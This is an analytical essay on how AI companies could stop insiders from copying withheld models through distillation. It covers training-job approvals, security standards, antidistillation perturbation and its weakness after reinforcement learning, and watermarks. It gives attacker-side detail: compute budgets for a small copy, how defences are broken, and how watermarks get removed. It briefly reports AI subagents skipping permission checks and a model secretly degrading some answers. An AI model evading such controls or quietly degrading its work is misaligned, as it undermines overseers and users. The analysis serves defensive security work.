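Anthropic has tried to measure how much a secure research environment reduces productivity. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan from February for a very small "mock secure research environment", with isolated networks and a few permitted remote connections. In May, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its roadmap, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the loss of productivity, but the roadmap gives no figure for that loss. The company had not concentrated on matching physical security.

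Anthropic plans to run models in isolated environments soon. That would protect the weights, but would limit distillation only if the models' answers also stayed inside. The company also thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If its doubts in May were right, the models most worth copying could arrive before it can isolate the research done with them.

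### Training the student on company machines

An insider could also train the student inside the company and try to remove only the finished model. The company would already have the outputs, suitable base models and enough processors. But the insider would then have to get the student past controls designed for weights. A student with 32 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes at one byte per weight, 40 times as much as the narrow collection it learned from. Anthropic also blocks people from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter, although it's unclear from its description whether this covers small experimental models.

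The company can intervene earlier by requiring approval for training jobs. Before a job starts, the researcher would state which model they are training, on what data, for what purpose and where the weights will go, and a colleague would have to agree. *Frontier Model Security* recommends a similar rule for access to every system involved in developing, training and running leading models. Under that rule, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it for a limited period and gives a business reason. Major technology companies already work this way. Approving each job would go further, because a researcher with a week's access to a training cluster could otherwise run many jobs for undeclared purposes.

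A rule that covers only large jobs would miss narrow copying. Suppose an insider trains a student with 32 billion active weights on 10,000 full sessions of 90,000 tokens each. By the calculation used earlier, this takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 120 GPU-hours, or 15 hours on eight GPUs. Such a job would look like an ordinary experiment at a large AI company. If the company reviewed only jobs above 1,000 GPU-hours, it would catch the 15,600 GPU-hour job estimated earlier for the broad collection but miss this one.

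The company could better decide which jobs need review by looking at their training data. It could require approval for any job that trains on the withheld model's outputs, however small. To do this, it needs labels that show which model wrote each file and that stay attached when someone copies the file. Anthropic's signatures on its internal token traffic might be a starting point. The reviewer should focus on who will receive the student model and whether the project needs it.

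The system that starts jobs has to enforce the rule itself, because agents start jobs too. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped its subagents from skipping permission checks in the deleted-jobs incident. An agent's request for approval should go to someone other than the person who started the agent, because otherwise an insider could approve their own job.

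### What published security standards cover

Developers' published standards are much more specific about weights than about outputs. Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights, and a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices. Some would also hinder a person collecting outputs. The software ban, for instance, could stop them from installing a file-transfer program. But none of the ten caps how many queries a person can make or how much text they can save. Anthropic has more than 100 controls, so it may have such caps but not have described them.

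In October 2024, Anthropic removed a commitment to protect against distillation attacks from its basic security standard, ASL-2, according to the change history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that models under that standard had not reached potentially harmful levels of capability, and that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. This was reasonable for the weaker models of the time, but it does not justify excluding a model like Mythos Preview from such a commitment.

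Anthropic's stronger standard, ASL-3, only partly covers insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a policy in which Anthropic lists corporate spies and internal employees among the attackers to defend against, but promises robust controls only against "basic insider risk". Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control from the standard. That month, it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Its August 2026 report still excludes them, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet defend against them.

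The company's reasons for the exclusion concerned other dangers and don't apply well to distillation. It argued that many people were more likely to get an unguarded model for making weapons through a jailbreak than through theft, but a single competitor with a copy could do serious commercial damage. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, but far more employees can query a model than can access its weights.

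The February report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Many engineers may meet this definition. An employee who can only query the model probably doesn't, so Anthropic's standard covers that person. But the standard aims to protect the weights, not the model's answers, so it may not cover copying the model through queries.

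The best-known outside standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. It sets out five security levels, based on how capable an attacker the system can withstand. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 most of those hackers' top-priority operations. The report is about weights, but it also covers copying through outputs. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists distillation among the report's attack methods, along with bribery, extortion and insider threats.

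*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly level 3. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart put them slightly lower, with most finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. Both estimates need a caveat about insiders, because Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, whom level 3 might seem to include. Moving up a level wouldn't necessarily protect outputs. The essay notes that level 4 requires hardware to enforce limits on outgoing data, whereas Anthropic enforces them through its network. Hardware limits are harder to switch off, but a gigabyte of text can still get through if the company sets them with terabytes of weights in mind.

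In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND extends its approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, identifying 44 ways to steal them and proposing five further security levels. RAND explains that, unlike weights, these insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Model outputs are similarly scattered, but a useful collection takes far more text than anyone could remember or pass on in conversation. Limits on volume should therefore work better for outputs than for insights, provided the company sets them for text.

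OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to models the company never releases. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes the framework's requirement for extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or seem likely to reach, "Critical" capability in certain dangerous areas. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August seem to fit this rule. But the essay criticises the framework for giving little detail about these safeguards. The rule also would not cover a model that OpenAI withheld only because it was useful to competitors. The essay proposes that companies give stronger protection to any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one, and consider protecting training data and algorithms too.

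Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter than its current standard. Once AI can automate research, it says, developers should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require internal rules on use, and restrictions or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. The recommendations concern catastrophic harm, so a company could follow them and still let an employee take enough text to copy a commercially valuable skill.

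## Does altering the model's outputs help when the users are staff?

Quotas limit how much text a person can take. Developers of public models also try to make the text less useful for training a student model, and the US agencies' September advisory recommends altering responses to suspicious requests. Inside a company, this defence would still work after an insider had got past the logs and quotas. But staff use a withheld model because its answers are good, and changes that make those answers less useful for training may also make them less useful to staff.

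### What developers change

The most common alteration is to replace the model's reasoning with a summary, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for customers. On Fable 5, Anthropic also alters the remarks an agent writes between tool calls, such as a note that it will check a file next. According to ai.rud.is, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites each remark of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. These remarks often explain why the agent took a step, so a student model could learn from them much as it learns from reasoning.

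Customers' software also stores the full reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new message so the model can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two newer restrictions on reusing this reasoning. The server checks that the reasoning comes back with the conversation that produced it, and on the newest models only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Developers may have to change software that shortens or edits earlier messages for legitimate reasons.

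Perturbation goes further and alters which tokens the model picks, so that the text teaches badly. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a student trained on it. In simplified form, it then picks token v with a probability proportional to

p(v) × exp(λ h(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's usual probability, h(v) is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength. In the tank problem, the teacher wrote "180" with probability 70%, "three" with 25% and the mistaken "60" with 5%. Suppose their harm scores are 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 56%, 33% and 11%. With λ = 1, they become 40%, 39% and 21%, so the teacher makes the mistake about one time in five instead of one in 20. The person who asked the question gets the same wrong answer as the student.

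Perturbation can also damage the reasoning while leaving the answer correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which antidistillation sampling produced the right answer after reasoning that contained meaningless fragments or switched to another language. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) finds that earlier methods produce reasoning traces that are either easy to recognise as altered or too obscure to help a reader. Both papers propose methods that should produce more readable text.

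### Anthropic's test of its summaries

In the Anthropic test described earlier, these alterations clearly reduced what base models learned about coding and hacking from production transcripts, but results in biology were mixed. One possible reason is that much of a biology answer's value is in the facts it states, which summarizing the reasoning doesn't change.

Altering the outputs can clearly reduce the gain from copying and still leave enough to be useful. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them. A bug also weakened the paraphrasing on one product for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

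According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was applying these defences only to Fable 5 when it published the results in August. Earlier models also had summarised reasoning, so this presumably means that only Fable 5 had both defences. Either way, the public model had protection that Mythos 5 lacked. Anthropic has since narrowed this difference by applying newer checks on encrypted reasoning to every account that uses Mythos 5.2.

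### Nine defences on one pair of models

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of altering a model's answers under the same conditions. A teacher model with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general conversation. For each alteration, Jiang trained a student model with 7 billion weights on the altered answers, and tested both the student and the altered answers. The table shows the strongest version of each alteration. Some of the teacher's scores were calculated from the percentage losses that Jiang reports.

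| Alteration | Student, maths | Student, coding | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

The mathematics test has 500 problems, so a student's score can move by two points through chance alone, and paraphrasing had no visible effect beyond that. Wrong answers were a worse option because they reduced accuracy for the people using the teacher by about 18 points and lowered the student's score by only about one.

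Only removing the reasoning seriously hurt the student's performance, and that result is hard to interpret. Jiang deleted the reasoning after the teacher had finished, which should have left the final answer unchanged. Yet the teacher's score fell to 12.6%, which suggests that the deletion often removed or garbled the answer too. If so, the student may have done badly partly because most of its mathematics examples lacked a usable answer, and not just because they lacked reasoning.

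The coding results are also weaker evidence than they look. Jiang judges a defence by dividing the score of the student trained on altered text by that of the student trained on unaltered text, without subtracting the student's score before training. The student could already code well, so it may have had little to learn from the teacher, which would leave little for a defence to prevent. The study covers only one pair of models, both from the same family, and a copier who did nothing to improve the collected data.

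*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a much better result with a method that rewrites the reasoning specifically to mislead a student model, whereas Jiang's paraphrases kept the meaning. The method cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and stronger students' accuracy fell more. Makers of near-copies start from strong models, so this would be encouraging for a developer worried about near-copies if the harm lasted through the rest of the student's training.

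### What happens if the student keeps training

Organisations that build leading models rarely stop training after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers have been testing defences too early, before the student model has undergone reinforcement learning. They know of no earlier study, by academics or developers, that measured the student after this step.

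They first checked whether a copier would have a reason to continue. They trained small models by reinforcement learning, by distillation, or by both in turn, and averaged the scores on three mathematics tests.

| Student | Before | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
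| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |

The combination did best for all five student models it was tried on, though for the Qwen models it beat reinforcement learning alone by at most about a point.

Distillation helps because reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct attempt only if the student makes one. If a student solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

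1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries. In 64 attempts, it has a 6% chance of getting at least one correct answer to reward. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 96%. If a defence holds the rate to half that, 2.5%, a test straight after distillation would show a large effect. But the student would still have an 80% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning could build on it.

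Javaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern with antidistillation sampling. They applied it at three strengths to a teacher with 1.5 billion weights, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. Students trained on the altered text at first did worse than one trained on clean text. After reinforcement learning, the gap had nearly closed at the two lower strengths, and those students also did better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher performed so badly that its text was hardly worth copying. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept in a product.

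They also found that summaries of reasoning gave only limited protection once the student went through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's test ended after distillation, so the reductions it measured might shrink if the students trained further.

The experiments used student models of at most 3 billion weights and covered only mathematics, so they don't show what would happen with a large model and long agent tasks. The results also matter less for a lone insider, because someone who can't afford reinforcement learning is left with the weaker student. Altered outputs may hold back an amateur but do little against an organisation that could make a near-copy.

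### Which copier the defence should stop

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that nobody can call a defence effective without stating what the attacker can do. They propose specifying three things: how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the interface accepts and returns.

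They too used antidistillation sampling as their example. In the range of settings they considered usable, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40% but also lowered the teacher's by 20%. Simple processing of the collected text, which requires no extra queries, raised the student's accuracy well above the figure in the original study. They warn that a defence with an overstated record could do more harm than no defence, because companies and regulators may rely on it and neglect better ones.

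Researchers need query quotas large enough for their work, the company already stores good prompts, and internal tools may show the model's full reasoning or even token probabilities. A defence that failed against an outside attacker with modest resources is unlikely to stop an insider with this access.

### What staff would lose

Altering a model's outputs can make it less useful to staff, as Anthropic's Model 2 illustrates. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. If perturbation cut Model 2's score by a tenth, as in the mildest of Javaheri and colleagues' settings, it would score 56.5% and lose most of its lead. A 30% cut would lower its score to 44%, and the company could then get better work from Mythos Preview, which it had already shared with partners.

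Perturbation would also distort safety tests. Developers measure a model's dangerous capabilities to help decide whether to release it, and a perturbed model would look less capable than it is. Perturbation would also make monitoring less reliable, since Anthropic's monitors rely on reading agents' reasoning. A company could run its tests and monitors on the original text and alter only what people see, but then it would have to store and protect the original.

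Summaries cost less, and many employees could do their work with them. The table sets out a plausible division.

| User | What the work requires | What the company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer using a coding agent | Exact code, commands and test results | Most of the reasoning |
| Contractor rating answers | The exact answer | Reasoning, unless the task is to rate it |
| Partner looking for software flaws | Exact findings and evidence | Most of the reasoning |
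| Researcher working out why a model fails | Full reasoning, unaltered | Little |
| Safety tester | Full reasoning, sometimes probabilities | Little |
| Researcher generating training data | Unaltered answers, often with reasoning | Little |

The people in the last three rows could also make the best use of what they took. Altering the outputs they receive would therefore protect the company most, but these are also the employees whose work it would damage most. The company can withhold the reasoning from other staff with only modest harm to their work.

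Anthropic has already tried one of these alterations on its own staff. In a note quoted by *Security Deep Dive*, an analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, a programmer wrote that Anthropic was paraphrasing text between tool calls only for its employees while it measured delay and capacity. The server attached a signature that let it restore the original text for the model on later turns. The note doesn't indicate whether staff missed the original wording.

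Outside developers noticed the change. *Fable 5 as an agent*, one developer's account, explains that only the text at the end of a turn is certain to be in the model's own words. The developer found no mention of this in Anthropic's documentation, but found the explanation in a user guide from Amazon, which resells access to the model. Someone debugging an agent could easily lose hours by mistaking a paraphrase for the model's original text.

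### Full reasoning on request

A company could show staff summaries of the model's reasoning by default and give the full reasoning to those with a reason to read it. It would store the full reasoning encrypted, decrypt it for a named person and project, and record each decryption. Someone who copied a folder of saved sessions would then get the answers and the agent's actions, but not the full reasoning.

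Giving only some users access to full reasoning reduces the number of people who could take the most useful material. If each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a year, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 3% when 300 of 5,000 users have access, compared with 39% when all 5,000 do. The other 4,700 could still copy answers and code, and in Jiang's coding test the student model learned just as well from these without any reasoning.

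Anthropic's restrictions for customers would need changing before a developer could use them to guard against its own employees. Anthropic explains that its system automatically links accounts belonging to the same parent organisation, so that colleagues can use each other's encrypted reasoning. That suits a customer whose staff share their work, but a developer guarding against its own staff would have to limit the use of encrypted reasoning to a single project or person.

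Some people would ask for full access just in case, and managers would find it easier to agree than to refuse. The company could let access lapse after each project and compare the list of people who have it with the list of those who have used it. Javaheri and colleagues think that judging related queries together would work better than altering single answers, but that outside attackers make this difficult by spreading their queries over many accounts. Judging queries together should be easier inside a company that can trace agents to the people who started them.

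### Why hidden alteration costs trust

Perturbation works best if its target doesn't know about it, which creates a further problem with staff. Anthropic learned how users react to hidden changes when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

The model had safeguards against requests for help with building leading AI models. According to the original system card passage, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective by changing its instructions, steering its internal activity or adding a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. They did not target distillation attempts, for which the model had separate safeguards that were visible from the start.

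Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics included people who usually support Anthropic on safety, and that Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science". By the next day the company had reversed the policy, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic's system card, revised on 11 June, describes the replacement. In the company's apps, an Opus model answers the flagged request and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request fails by default and the response gives a reason.

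Anthropic warned that the new, more open version might give users more false alarms while the company refined it. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

The reaction was out of proportion to the 0.03% of traffic affected, but users had no way of knowing whether theirs was included. The same share would be serious inside a company. By the earlier estimate, a busy researcher's agents send about 48,000 requests a day, so around 14 answers a day would be secretly worse than the model could produce. When an experiment failed, the researcher wouldn't be able to tell whether the cause was a bad idea or bad help from the model. The original safeguards also targeted work such as building training systems and designing AI chips, which many of an AI company's staff do all day.

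Degrading answers only for people the company suspects would damage many innocent users' research, since the simple alarm in the earlier example flagged about 50 innocent users for each collector. With stronger evidence, the company can suspend the person's access or ask them what they are doing, without deceiving anyone.

### Marks that can identify a copy

A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's text that only someone with a secret key can detect. It doesn't prevent staff from training another model on the text, but a model trained on enough of it may pick up a weaker version of the pattern, which could later show where its training data came from. Trade secret cases are hard to win without such evidence.

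In one common kind of watermark, the key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, with a new division at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens. If a text of T tokens contains g favoured ones, the strength of the evidence is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If tokens were independent, a z of 4 or more would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 unmarked texts. Text with 60% favoured tokens reaches a z of 4 after 400 tokens. A student that had learned only a slight preference, say 51%, would reach it after 40,000 tokens, which are easy to collect from a model that anyone can query. If the stolen text made up a small part of the student's training and left a preference of only 50.1%, the company would need 4 million tokens.

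The company could give each user a separate key and try to identify the person as well as the source. With 5,000 keys to check, a threshold of 4 would wrongly match somebody about 15% of the time. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces this to about one in 700 and requires only moderately more text, 62,500 tokens from the 51% student.

A match would identify the person whose session produced the text, who may not be the thief. If someone copied a colleague's saved sessions, the stolen text would carry the colleague's mark. Investigators would therefore have to combine a match with the record of who opened those files. A company that dismissed people based on the mark alone would eventually dismiss the wrong person.

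If staff use a withheld model to generate training data for a public one, the public model may acquire the mark, and so may a student distilled from the public model. The mark would then no longer prove that anything had left the company improperly. The company could use a different key for authorised training data, or leave that data unmarked and guard it more closely.

Watermarks also work least well in some of the most valuable text. In ordinary prose, the model can favour one of many suitable words without harm, but in a calculation or a line of code often only one token is right, so the model must leave it unmarked or risk a mistake. Rephrasing can also remove a watermark, and Javaheri and colleagues cite research showing that watermarks often fail in this way. *Trace Rewriting* offers a way to embed a watermark in reasoning traces, but this would not identify someone who took only answers.

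A mark can deter copying even if it doesn't survive every time. An employee who thinks there is a one in three chance that a published copy could be traced to them has a good reason not to make one. Staff need to know that the marks exist, but not the keys. The company can announce the marks without weakening them much, whereas perturbation works only if people don't notice it. A thief who keeps the student model private has less to fear, because the company has to query a model to test it for the mark.
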